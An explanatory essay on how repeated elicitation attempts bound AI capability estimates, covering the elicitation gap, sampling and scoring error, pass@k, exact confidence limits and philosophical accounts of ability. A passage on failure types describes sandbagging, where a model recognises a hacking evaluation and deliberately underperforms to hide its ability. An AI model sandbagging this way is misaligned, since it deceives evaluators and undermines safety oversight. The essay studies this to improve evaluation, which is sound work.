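# Lower bounds on AI model capability from repeated elicitation attempts

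## What is being estimated when a model is tested many times

Capability evaluations test what AI models can do. Companies, government institutes and independent researchers run them partly to judge whether someone could use a new model to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and so what safeguards it needs before release. The results depend heavily on how the testers run the model. A language model often answers the same question differently on different occasions, and its performance changes with its tools, the software around it and the wording of its instructions. Capability elicitation means adjusting a finished model's prompts, tools, settings or training to measure what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line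 or the internet, and generating several answers and choosing the best.

Evaluators often try many ways of running a model, repeat each of them, and report the best result as a lower bound on the model's capability. This inference has some support, because poor elicitation can hide an ability but can't create one. But luck and scoring mistakes can raise a score as well as lower it, and the highest of many scores tends to be one they have raised. Evaluators need to define what the best result is meant to bound before they can judge whether it is a valid lower bound.

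### One model, several results

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. For example, an agent that takes 100 actions on a level that people finish in 10 scores 1% on that level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes early tests of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 with and without a custom harness. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the program around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and keep notes. On a variant of one game, TR87, the model scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the custom one. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways.

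The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, came close to treating 0.0% as the real figure and 97.1% as an artefact. It accepted that the model could perceive the games well enough to solve them, but held that a score from a hand-built harness partly reflects the intelligence of the people who built it, so it kept such harnesses off its official leaderboard. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human play.

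OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in that setup, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history, as it does in its own products. With these changes, the model also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, the creator of the benchmark series, who saw a possible problem of parity between providers but found it acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

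The foundation has since begun publishing both kinds of result. For OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores between 17.5% and 62.7% under its provider-neutral harness, depending on the reasoning effort setting, and between 96.7% and 99.9% under a harness that preserves the model's reasoning. These twelve scores for one model on one set of games can all be correct, since each describes the model together with a particular way of running it. The neutral harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the other shows how far Astra can get with OpenAI's own features.

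### The attainable success rate

An elicitation procedure is one complete way of running the model, consisting of the prompt, tools, scaffold, sampling settings, budget and any fine-tuning. An attempt is one run of one procedure on one task. The scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded.

The word "complete" matters because small parts of a procedure can change the result a lot. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) built short artificial episodes in which a model sees a fact early on and later has to pick it from ten options. A low-cost OpenAI model was right in all 200 episodes when it could see the full history. When the harness kept only the most recent turns and the model could not look the fact up again, it was right in 15 of 200, about what guessing would give. Lencevicius also analysed a 63-point gap between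 the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap when the system prompt included one sentence inviting the model to carry notes forward, and 43% without that sentence. These last figures come from a single counted run per configuration and game, so the exact shares may not replicate.

Now take a stated set of N tasks and a procedure e. On each task i, an attempt under e has some true probability of success, pᵢ(e). The true success rate of the procedure is the average of these probabilities:

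p(e) = [p₁(e) + p₂(e) + … + p_N(e)] / N

Nobody observes p(e) directly. It is the figure that the observed score would settle on if the evaluators could repeat every task forever with a perfect scorer. (ARC-AGI-3 awards points for efficiency as well as success, but everything below works in the same way for an average score.)

Evaluators can only consider procedures within some effort budget, a limit on money, compute, time and expertise. The attainable success rate, A, is the highest p(e) that any procedure within the budget would reach on the stated tasks. The elicitation gap, A − p(e), is therefore zero or positive for every procedure within the budget.

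The inequality holds for true rates, but an observed score can easily exceed A. If the best procedure has a true rate of 20%, five attempts at a task with that chance of success will produce two or more successes about 26% of the time. A report of "at least 40%" would then be wrong.

The value of A depends heavily on the budget. If a scaffold could contain anything, replaying human games would put A at 100% on the public games for practically any model. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini, and the best of these raised its score by 0.423 to 0.912, partly by working out the structure of the tasks in advance and solving some steps with ordinary code. An evaluator should count this gain when estimating what a customer could get done with the small model, but it is much weaker evidence of what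 the model has learned.

The budget should also fit the users being considered. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it naive to infer that outsiders cannot cause harm with a model merely because the evaluators could not, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. In the notation here, a larger budget contains every procedure in a smaller one and perhaps some better ones, so A can only stay the same or rise as the budget grows, and a figure for A means very little unless the budget is stated.

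Giving a model a more elaborate scaffold is different from giving it a bigger budget, and can lower its score. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a coding model with 32 billion parameters that scored 66.57 at writing missing methods without a scaffold, but 39.62 inside one that allowed it ten steps. With 75 steps it scored 63.51. A sibling model with 7 billion parameters scored higher inside the ten-step scaffold (24.51) than without one (5.85). Evaluators therefore cannot know in advance which procedure will come closest to A, and the best procedure for one model may not be the best for another. In a controlled comparison on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the most capable Anthropic model gained most from structured scaffolds on the harder level, contrary to the paper's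 advance prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points.

A belongs to a single procedure applied to all the tasks, and taking the best result on each task can give a much higher score. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five coding scaffolds using GPT-4o on 300 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues and at least one scaffold solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that choosing the best scaffold for each task would give two models 100% on CORE-Bench v1.1. That choice requires knowing the results beforehand. A real procedure could run all five scaffolds and submit one answer per task, but it would match the combined score only if it could identify the right answer without help from the scorer. Some of the 37 extra issues solved in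 the GPT-4o comparison may also be due more to having five attempts than to differences between the scaffolds.

### Four meanings of "the model can do it"

People use this phrase for at least four different claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

A claim that a model can do a task sometimes means that it has done the task once. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 write a simple iPhone application and get it published in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a total cost of about $1,000. This shows that the task is possible under those conditions but, as Kapoor and colleagues note, we may learn little from a single success of this kind about what to expect from a typical attempt.

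Saying that a model can do a task can also mean that it succeeds at a stated rate, for instance that p(e) is at least 80%. A company needs this kind of claim before handing a job to the model, and no single run can support it.

A third meaning is that the model succeeds at least once in k tries. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which evaluators call pass@k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) uses "accuracy" for success in a single attempt and "capability" for whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. This definition of capability needs a minimum probability, typically set between 0.1% and 1%, because a language model that samples its words at random gives every possible answer some tiny probability, so every model would otherwise count as capable of everything. Ranking models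 by pass@k instead of single-attempt success rate can reverse their order. Suppose one model solves the first of two tasks 90% of the time and never solves the second, while another model solves each task 20% of the time. The first model has the higher average success rate, 45% against 20%, but with ten tries at each task it solves half of them on average, while the other model solves about 89%.

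Finally, the phrase may mean that the model would succeed with more elicitation effort. This is a claim about A, or about A under a larger budget than anyone has yet used. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish the game in its demonstration was a conjecture until OpenAI changed the two settings, and then it became a report of a success. The claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed on BP35 is still a conjecture as far as those two tests go, because we cannot infer from two scores of 0.0% what a third procedure would have produced.

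Safety evaluators mostly care about what a model could do with further elicitation effort, but most of their evidence supports other kinds of claims. Much of the difficulty with lower bounds comes from unknowingly treating evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another.

### More runs and more tasks

"We tested it many times" is ambiguous too. An evaluator can run the same tasks again or add new tasks, and these reduce different uncertainties. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to a fixed question, from data noise, which comes from having drawn these questions rather than other equally good ones. For a single attempt on a randomly drawn task, the two variances add up to the total. With N independently drawn tasks and K independent attempts at each, the variance of the average score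 is

(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N

More attempts per task shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

Suppose a model has a true success rate of 30% over a large population of tasks, with a data variance of 0.10 and a prediction variance of 0.11. One attempt at each of 50 tasks gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Ten attempts at each task reduce this to 4.7 points, and even unlimited attempts would only reduce it to 4.5. Spreading the 500 attempts over 500 different tasks gives a standard error of 2.0 points.

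Repeated runs are still useful. If the claim concerns only those 50 tasks, there is no data noise, and ten attempts at each give a standard error of about 1.5 points. Wang accepts this when the particular questions matter in themselves, as with a set of important open problems, but argues that most evaluations are meant to measure a wider ability. Wang's measurements also show that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise when evaluators compare two models on the same questions, so averaging over repeated runs helps a good deal there. Anyone using the definition of A therefore has to specify whether the "stated set of tasks" is the whole subject or a sample from something larger.

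Trying a new procedure changes which p(e) the evaluators are estimating, and may bring them closer to A. A thousand runs of one poor scaffold will give a precise estimate of that scaffold's success rate but won't narrow the elicitation gap.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

The search for a model's ceiling yields a lower bound on it, though the field's terms can suggest otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues call best-case testing "upper-bound elicitation", and the AI Security Institute speaks of evaluating models at the upper limit of their abilities. Both phrases describe the aim of the search, not its result. If some procedure within the budget has a true success rate of 40%, then A is at least 40%, and it may be 45% or 95%. A developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper bound on A, which the best result found so far does not provide by itself.

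OpenAI uses "upper bound" in another sense. According to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, the company counts refusals as successes in some tests to get a "conservative upper bound on performance". The reasoning is that a model that refuses a dangerous request might have been able to fulfil it. Apart from sampling and scoring error, counting every refusal as a success does give an upper limit on the capability missed because of refusals under that procedure. It gives no upper limit for the tasks that the model attempted and failed, some of which it might complete with a better scaffold.

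## Do failed attempts err in only one direction?

The case for treating the best result as a lower bound depends on a difference between successes and failures. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A model cannot succeed at a task that it cannot do.
2. A model can fail at a task that it can do, for many reasons besides inability.
3. So a success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure does not show that it can't.
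4. So the best result from many attempts is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task "conclusively establishes" an AI system's capability, which sets a lower bound on what the system can do. They see no matching upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited a capability as well as possible. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this view "a commonplace of AI evaluation".

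Barnett and Thiergart caution that a capability shown in one context may not carry over to another. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test set, evaluators can predict a similar share on other questions from that set, but not necessarily how well the model would do in real cyberattacks. The two mainly worry that people may get more out of the model in the real world, for instance by finding approaches that the evaluators never tested. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can optimise a model for any task specified precisely enough to put in a benchmark, so a model may do well on the benchmark without having the wider ability. The argument is therefore strongest when the claim concerns only the tasks that the evaluators used.

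### Why capable models fail

The second premise is hard to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt, though she presumably had the ability to make it.

Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that could have completed a task but met a CAPTCHA, hit a limit on how often they could use a service, or got stuck on a badly built interface. To deal with such problems, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, proposed in its March 2024 guidelines that evaluators first improve the agent on a development set of tasks and then measure it on a separate test set. Evaluators look at why each attempt failed and treat the failure according to its type.

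METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and has an easy fix that would work for nearly all tasks. For example, a bug in the agent's code might cut off part of the task instructions. Evaluators should correct these failures even during the final test. They can fix the problem and run the task again, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

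A "real" failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model might reason incorrectly about a tricky technical concept. Evaluators should try hard to remove such failures on the development set, through training or a better scaffold, but any that remain in the final test count as failures.

A tradeoff failure has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause trouble on other tasks. For example, an agent might check each step so carefully that it uses up its token budget before finishing. Telling it to hurry would help here but might make it careless on other tasks. METR lets evaluators either correct these failures during the test, as they would spurious ones, or work on them only beforehand and accept whatever failures remain.

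Even a "real" failure does not show that the model lacks the ability. According to METR's guidelines, the cause may be a limit of the model or a scaffold that is too crude, where a better one would take a lot of work to build or identify. METR describes its three types of failure as reasoned guesses not confirmed by experiment, so evaluators may find them hard to tell apart in practice. But the second premise doesn't depend on the classification. One agent that fails because it never saw the full instructions is enough to show that agents can fail for reasons other than inability.

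Correcting for spurious failures is riskier for the lower bound than identifying them. METR wants a score that represents what the model could do with moderate further work, and counting a spurious failure as a success serves that aim. However, the resulting score includes successes that never happened, as do OpenAI's scores in some tests where it counts refusals as successes. Rerunning failed tasks can also inflate the score if evaluators are too quick to call failures spurious. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed on 51% of tasks if it gets a second run after every failure.

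METR's guidelines are stricter about corrections that lower a score than about those that raise it. A significantly lower score after evaluators have removed or repeated runs counts as evidence of gaming. Evaluators may change and rerun a task because of a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or if a new human test shows that the task has become easier. This makes sense if the main danger is a developer trying to make a model look harmless, but it also leaves more room for errors that make the model look too capable.

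A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a system might recognise a test for hacking ability and deliberately do badly. Mahran gives a general reason why a model can hide an ability but can't fake one so easily. Suppose a model can distinguish every pair of inputs that its evaluator can. If it also has information about how the evaluator distinguishes them, it can ignore some of the differences and answer as a cruder model would. But a model that can't distinguish two inputs must answer both the same way, so it will get at least one wrong if the right answers differ. Mahran proves that behavioural tests can therefore establish a minimum for the distinctions a model draws, but never a maximum.

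This result supports the asymmetry in the argument, but only part of the first premise. It concerns only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a capability but not sufficient. As Mahran notes, a system that copies its input back to the user responds differently to every input but may be unable to do anything else. The evaluator also has to try both inputs, because a program that answers "57" to every question will appear able to add if it is only asked 23 + 34.

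### Lucky successes

The philosopher Anthony Kenny objects to the first premise on the grounds that success can come from luck. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot do it again. Kenny holds that this player does not have the ability to hit the bull. If he is right, an agent can succeed at something without having the ability to do it, and the first premise is false.

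Boylan concludes in *Does Success Entail Ability?* that success does not strictly entail ability, though the premise has some support. He observes that it sounds absurd to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will." And once a terrible player has hit the bullseye, we have to concede that he was able to hit it on that throw. A variation on Kenny's example shows why the entailment still fails. A player never misses the board but has little control over where on it the dart lands. If the board is divided into a million small numbered regions, he knows that the next dart will hit one of them, but it would be an incredible boast to claim that there is a particular region he can hit.

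Evaluators meet the same problem when they give a model many tasks. Suppose a model can only guess at random on 1,000 questions with ten options each. An evaluator who lists every question the model has ever answered correctly will credit it with about 100 after one round and about 650 after ten. The list is almost no evidence of which questions the model can answer without guessing, even though every entry records a real success.

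It is less clear whether a system that works partly by chance is able to do something. *Ability, control, and chance* imagines a machine that fires a dart in a random direction every minute. Its author is somewhat tempted to say that the machine is able to hit the bullseye on the next throw, but suspects that this temptation may come from thinking of the random choice of direction as a kind of decision. Language models usually choose their words partly at random too, so our intuitions about human skill may be a poor guide to them. For some risks, it may not matter much whether we use the word "ability", because a rare success could do as much harm as a reliable one if an attacker can cheaply run a model thousands of times and recognise the one output that works.

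One way to exclude flukes is to define ability in terms of what happens when someone tries. Under the traditional definition, people can do whatever they would do if they tried. Philosophers have adapted this to AI models by saying that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model is "trying" if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Evaluators can test for trying by changing the question. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model following an instruction to always answer "57" would fail the first check.

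The adapted account keeps the second premise, because success under one set of conditions is enough, and failures under other conditions do not count against the model. It replaces the first premise with a stricter one, under which a single success establishes an ability only if it is part of a reliable pattern that comes from doing the task in question.

Refusals also complicate the conditional definition of ability. Kenny (1976), in *Human Abilities and Dynamic Modalities*, objected to its simplest form that "one becomes omnipotent by never trying." A model that always refuses to write malware has never tried and failed, so the simple definition would credit it with the ability. The adapted account requires more than an absence of failed tries, but evaluators who apply it by discarding every output that isn't a real try can face a milder version of the problem. If a model refuses 97 requests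 out of 100 and completes the other three, it has succeeded every time it tried, but three successes are very little evidence of reliability.

Like Kim and colleagues' definition of capability, the adapted account needs a minimum success rate, and there is no single right one. Someone assessing whether a model could help make a weapon may reasonably choose a much lower minimum than a company that wants to automate its accounts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets the minimum high enough to exclude "lucky guesses", which may leave many tasks that are neither within a model's capability nor effectively impossible for it.

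None of these objections affects a weaker version of the first premise, which is that an attempt with no chance of success will not succeed. One correctly scored success therefore shows that the procedure has a non-zero success rate on that task under the conditions of the test, and those conditions are part of the finding. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how the evaluators elicited them.

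A non-zero success rate can be very small. A procedure that works once in 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of producing at least one success in 100 attempts. METR therefore lists several patterns of success as warning signs. If an agent sometimes succeeds at very hard tasks, or if its scores on one task vary widely (METR's example is 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale), a lucky guess may be enough to do well.

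### The three parts of an observed score

Evaluators usually report a percentage, as in the 60% example, rather than just claiming that the success rate is above zero. The argument from successes and failures does not carry over to percentages, because a percentage is an estimate and can be too high even if the evaluators recorded every attempt correctly.

The reasons become clearer if we build up an observed score in stages, starting from the attainable success rate A. The evaluators use a procedure whose true success rate is lower than A by the elicitation gap, g, so its true rate is A − g. They run it a limited number of times, and the share of attempts that really succeed differs from the true rate by a sampling error, s. Finally, the scorer makes mistakes, so the share of attempts that it marks as successes differs from the share that really succeeded by a scoring error, m. Putting these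 together:

observed score = A − g + s + m

Of the three, only g has a fixed sign, since no procedure within the effort budget has a true rate above A. Sampling error is positive when the model is lucky and negative when it is unlucky, and averages out to zero over many repetitions. (If the claim is about a wider population of tasks, s also includes the luck of which tasks the evaluators happened to draw.)

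Scoring error, m, can also go either way, but there is no reason to expect it to average out. It is the share of attempts wrongly marked as successes minus the share wrongly marked as failures. If a scorer passes three wrong answers and fails one right answer in 50 attempts, m is +4 percentage points. Under Mahran's framework, a scorer with limited discernment will make such mistakes. If two questions look identical to the scorer but have different right answers, it will apply the same standard to both, and so must wrongly accept or reject some possible answer to at least one of them. More attempts at the same questions will not remove this fault.

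METR's spurious failures affect different terms in the formula. Cutting off the instructions makes the procedure worse, so it increases g. A scoring program that rejects correct work, which METR also lists, makes m negative. A refusal increases g if some other procedure within the budget would have got the model to complete the task. Counting the refusal as a success doesn't change g but raises m, which offsets the refusal's effect on g only if the model would in fact have completed the task.

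By the formula, the best result is a true lower bound (no higher than A) if and only if s + m is no greater than g. The shortfall from imperfect elicitation has to be at least as large as the combined effect of luck and scoring mistakes. When elicitation is poor, g is large, so the lower bound is probably true but may be far too low to be useful. As evaluators get better at elicitation, g shrinks, and a lucky run is more likely to push the observed score above A. Suppose evaluators have found the best possible procedure, its true success rate is 40% on every task, and the scorer is perfect. With one attempt at each of 50 tasks, the observed score will still be higher than A about 44% of the time.

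When evaluators try several procedures and report the highest score, that score tends to come from a procedure with a small g, which is why they search. But it also tends to come from one with a large s and a large m, since evaluators can't tell from a high score which of the three produced it. g can never fall below zero, but each new procedure is another chance for s and m to be large and positive. A long enough search can therefore push the best result well past A, whereas under the original argument each new procedure could only bring it closer to A from below.

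In an invented example, evaluators run three procedures once each on the same 50 tasks. They don't know that the attainable success rate is 40%.

| Procedure | True success rate | g | s | m | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20% | 20 | +4 | −2 | 22% |
| Scaffold with tools | 36% | 4 | −6 | 0 | 30% |
| Scaffold with several drafts | 30% | 10 | +10 | +4 | 44% |

The scaffold with tools is the best of the three, solving 18 of the 50 tasks on average, but this time it was unlucky and solved 15. The scaffold with several drafts solves 15 on average, but this time it solved 20, and the scorer also accepted two wrong answers, which raised its score to 22. The evaluators see only the final scores, so they wrongly conclude that the scaffold with several drafts is the best and that the model can solve at least 44% of the tasks.

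If the third procedure has a 30% chance of solving each task, it will solve 20 or more of the 50 about 8% of the time. With only three procedures, the evaluators would need some bad luck to be misled this badly, but with 20 or 30 procedures, it would be no surprise if at least one scored this high.

If the evaluators reran all three procedures many times with the same scorer, and it kept making mistakes at the same rate, the luck would even out and the scores would settle at about 18%, 36% and 34%. The scaffold with tools would now score highest, and its score would be a true lower bound on A. The score of the scaffold with several drafts would still be four points above its true success rate, however many times they ran it, and they could discover the error only by checking the answers themselves.

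## Combining repeated attempts with one procedure

If the scorer makes no mistakes and the evaluators chose one procedure in advance, rather than picking the best of several afterwards, the observed score can exceed the attainable success rate, A, only through luck. To allow for luck, evaluators can report a lower confidence limit instead of the score. This limit is calculated from the data by a method that gives a number above the true value with at most a stated probability, here 5%. A lower limit on one procedure's true success rate is also a lower limit on A.

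### The exact lower limit

Suppose a model succeeds in x of n independent attempts at a task, each with the same unknown chance of success, p. For any candidate value of p, evaluators can calculate how often a model with that success rate would do at least this well. If p is very low, x successes would be a remarkable piece of luck. The exact lower limit, or Clopper–Pearson limit, is the value of p at which the chance of x or more successes is 5%:

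C(n, x) pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ + C(n, x+1) pˣ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ⁻¹ + … + pⁿ = 0.05

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x attempts out of n.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a 32-step task on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in three of them. A model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed at least three times in ten attempts only 1.2% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% would do so 32% of the time. This probability reaches 5% at a true rate of 8.7%, so although the observed rate is 30%, the lower limit at 95% confidence is only about 9%.

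AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two more counts for the same network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, which gives a lower limit of about 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Pooling the two Mythos results as nine successes in 20 would give a limit of 26%, but that limit would describe neither version. The counts are weak evidence that the newer version is better at this task. If both versions had the same success rate, the newer one would get six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time.

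The limit rises towards the observed rate as the number of attempts grows. Thirty successes in 100 attempts give a limit of about 22%, compared with 9% for three in ten. For a single success, the equation simplifies to 1 − 0.95^(1/n), so one success in 100 attempts gives a limit of only 0.05%, and the true rate could be 20 times lower than the observed 1%.

The limit is called "exact" because it uses the true probability of each count instead of a bell-curve approximation. The usual bell-curve formula fails when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. It gives a negative limit for one success in 100, and a limit of 100% for ten successes in ten, where the exact limit is 74%. The exact rule is somewhat cautious because successes come in whole numbers. With ten attempts and a true rate of 20%, the limit exceeds the true rate only if the model succeeds five or more times. This happens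 3.3% of the time, less than the 5% the rule allows.

### Success at least once, or every time

A user who can run a model repeatedly may only need it to succeed once. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, since all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k rises with p, so evaluators can get a lower limit on it by putting the exact lower limit on p into the formula. With three successes in ten, the lower limit on the chance of at least one full completion in ten further attempts is about 60%.

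Estimating pass@k itself is slightly trickier. It is tempting to put the observed success rate into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that the result is too low on average. They proposed a different estimator for n attempts with c successes. Imagine drawing k of the n attempts at random without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible draws, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so the share with at least one success is

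1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, suppose a model succeeds twice in ten attempts and we want to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of these contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Plugging the raw success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 0.67.

The estimator is right on average because any k of the n attempts are k independent attempts. Plugging in the raw rate amounts to drawing k attempts and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failure can come up several times. If the true rate is 20%, the true pass@5 is 0.67. Over many sets of ten attempts, the estimator averages 0.67, while the plug-in method averages only 0.59. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k, so one model can look better than another because evaluators ran it more often.

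But an estimate that is right on average will often be too high in a particular case, so it is not a lower bound. For two successes in ten attempts, the exact lower limit on p is 3.7%, which makes the lower limit on pass@5 just 17%.

Other uses require the model to succeed every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes customer service tasks, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a single task with success probability p, this is pᵏ, which can be estimated from c successes in n attempts as C(c, k) / C(n, k). With two successes in ten attempts, the model has an estimated 38% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries, but only a 2% chance of succeeding both times.

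The two measures can differ widely on the same runs. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 54% of the tasks, and in all three on 31%. It solved 11 tasks on some attempts but not on others. Whether an evaluator should say the model "can do" these 11 tasks depends on which of the earlier meanings of that phrase they are using.

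### Guessing, and recognising the right answer

Guessing alone can produce a high pass@k, as in the earlier example with ten options per question. With four options, ten random guesses have a 94% chance of including the right answer.

Open-ended questions can have the same problem if they have few plausible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on probability problems with only 30 distinct answers across the test set. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model got every problem right at least once. Dragoi and colleagues argue that pass@k at large k does not separate ability from chance, and propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves at least a given fraction of the time. On a wider set of mathematical problems, the same model's average success rate was 8.3%. It solved 14.9% of the problems at least a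 fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time.

Another suggestion is to keep k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, since more tries give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. This may work when there are many possible answers, but it does little for multiple-choice questions. With four options, guessing has a 44% chance of producing at least one correct answer at k = 2 and a 99.99% chance at k = 32. Evaluators can instead compare the lower limit for a single attempt with the guessing rate, which is 25% for four options. If a model gets five of ten different four-option questions right, its lower limit is 22%, so the evaluators cannot rule out guessing. With six right, the limit is 30%, just above the guessing rate.

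Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k attempts, picked by an "oracle" that already knows the tests. One of their models, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they submitted only the attempt whose tokens the model had given the highest average probability, they solved 44.5%, which is about a sixth of the gain from repeated attempts.

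The task determines how much of the remaining gain a user can get. A programmer with a good set of tests can run all 100 programs and keep one that works, but someone who gets 100 different answers to a medical question may be no better off than with one. As when they run several scaffolds and submit one answer, evaluators can count pass@k towards A only if the tasks allow k submissions or the budget includes a reliable way to check the answers.

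The best settings may also depend on k. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For one of Chen and colleagues' smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training may raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its pass@256, so it gives results for 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts. Kapoor and colleagues similarly recommend publishing pass@k or the success rate per dollar alongside a best case, where evaluators can afford it.

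### Tasks of unequal difficulty

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out that pass@k for a single task adds no information beyond the single-attempt success rate, because it can be calculated from that rate. For a set of tasks, average pass@k also depends on how the success rates vary across tasks, so putting the average rate into the single-task formula can give a badly wrong answer.

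Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which their largest model succeeded 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. The table shows what happens with repeated attempts. Its last row shows the result of wrongly assuming that all three problems have the average success rate.

| Problem | One attempt | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 100% | 100% | 35% |
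| Medium | 17% | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 0% |
| True average | 36% | 63% | 80% | 12% |
| Formula applied to the average rate | 36% | 99% | 100% | 0.003% |

Extra attempts help little on either the easy problem, which the model nearly always solves anyway, or the hard one. The single-task formula therefore overstates the average chance of succeeding at least once. It also understates the average chance of succeeding every time, because the easy problem alone keeps that average well above zero.

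This error can be large in real data too. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that on the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of tasks. If every task had a 61% success rate, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 2% of tasks. Evaluators should therefore calculate pass@k or pass^k separately for each task and then average the results.

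Unequal difficulty also makes it hard to predict what many more attempts would achieve. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on 128 mathematical problems, but found that the average over all the problems improved much more slowly. They attribute the slower improvement to a group of problems with tiny success rates, which make up more and more of the remaining failures as the model solves the others.

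Suppose tasks have success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The average chance of failing all k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts. For a single task with a 50% success rate, the chance of failing all ten would be 0.1%.

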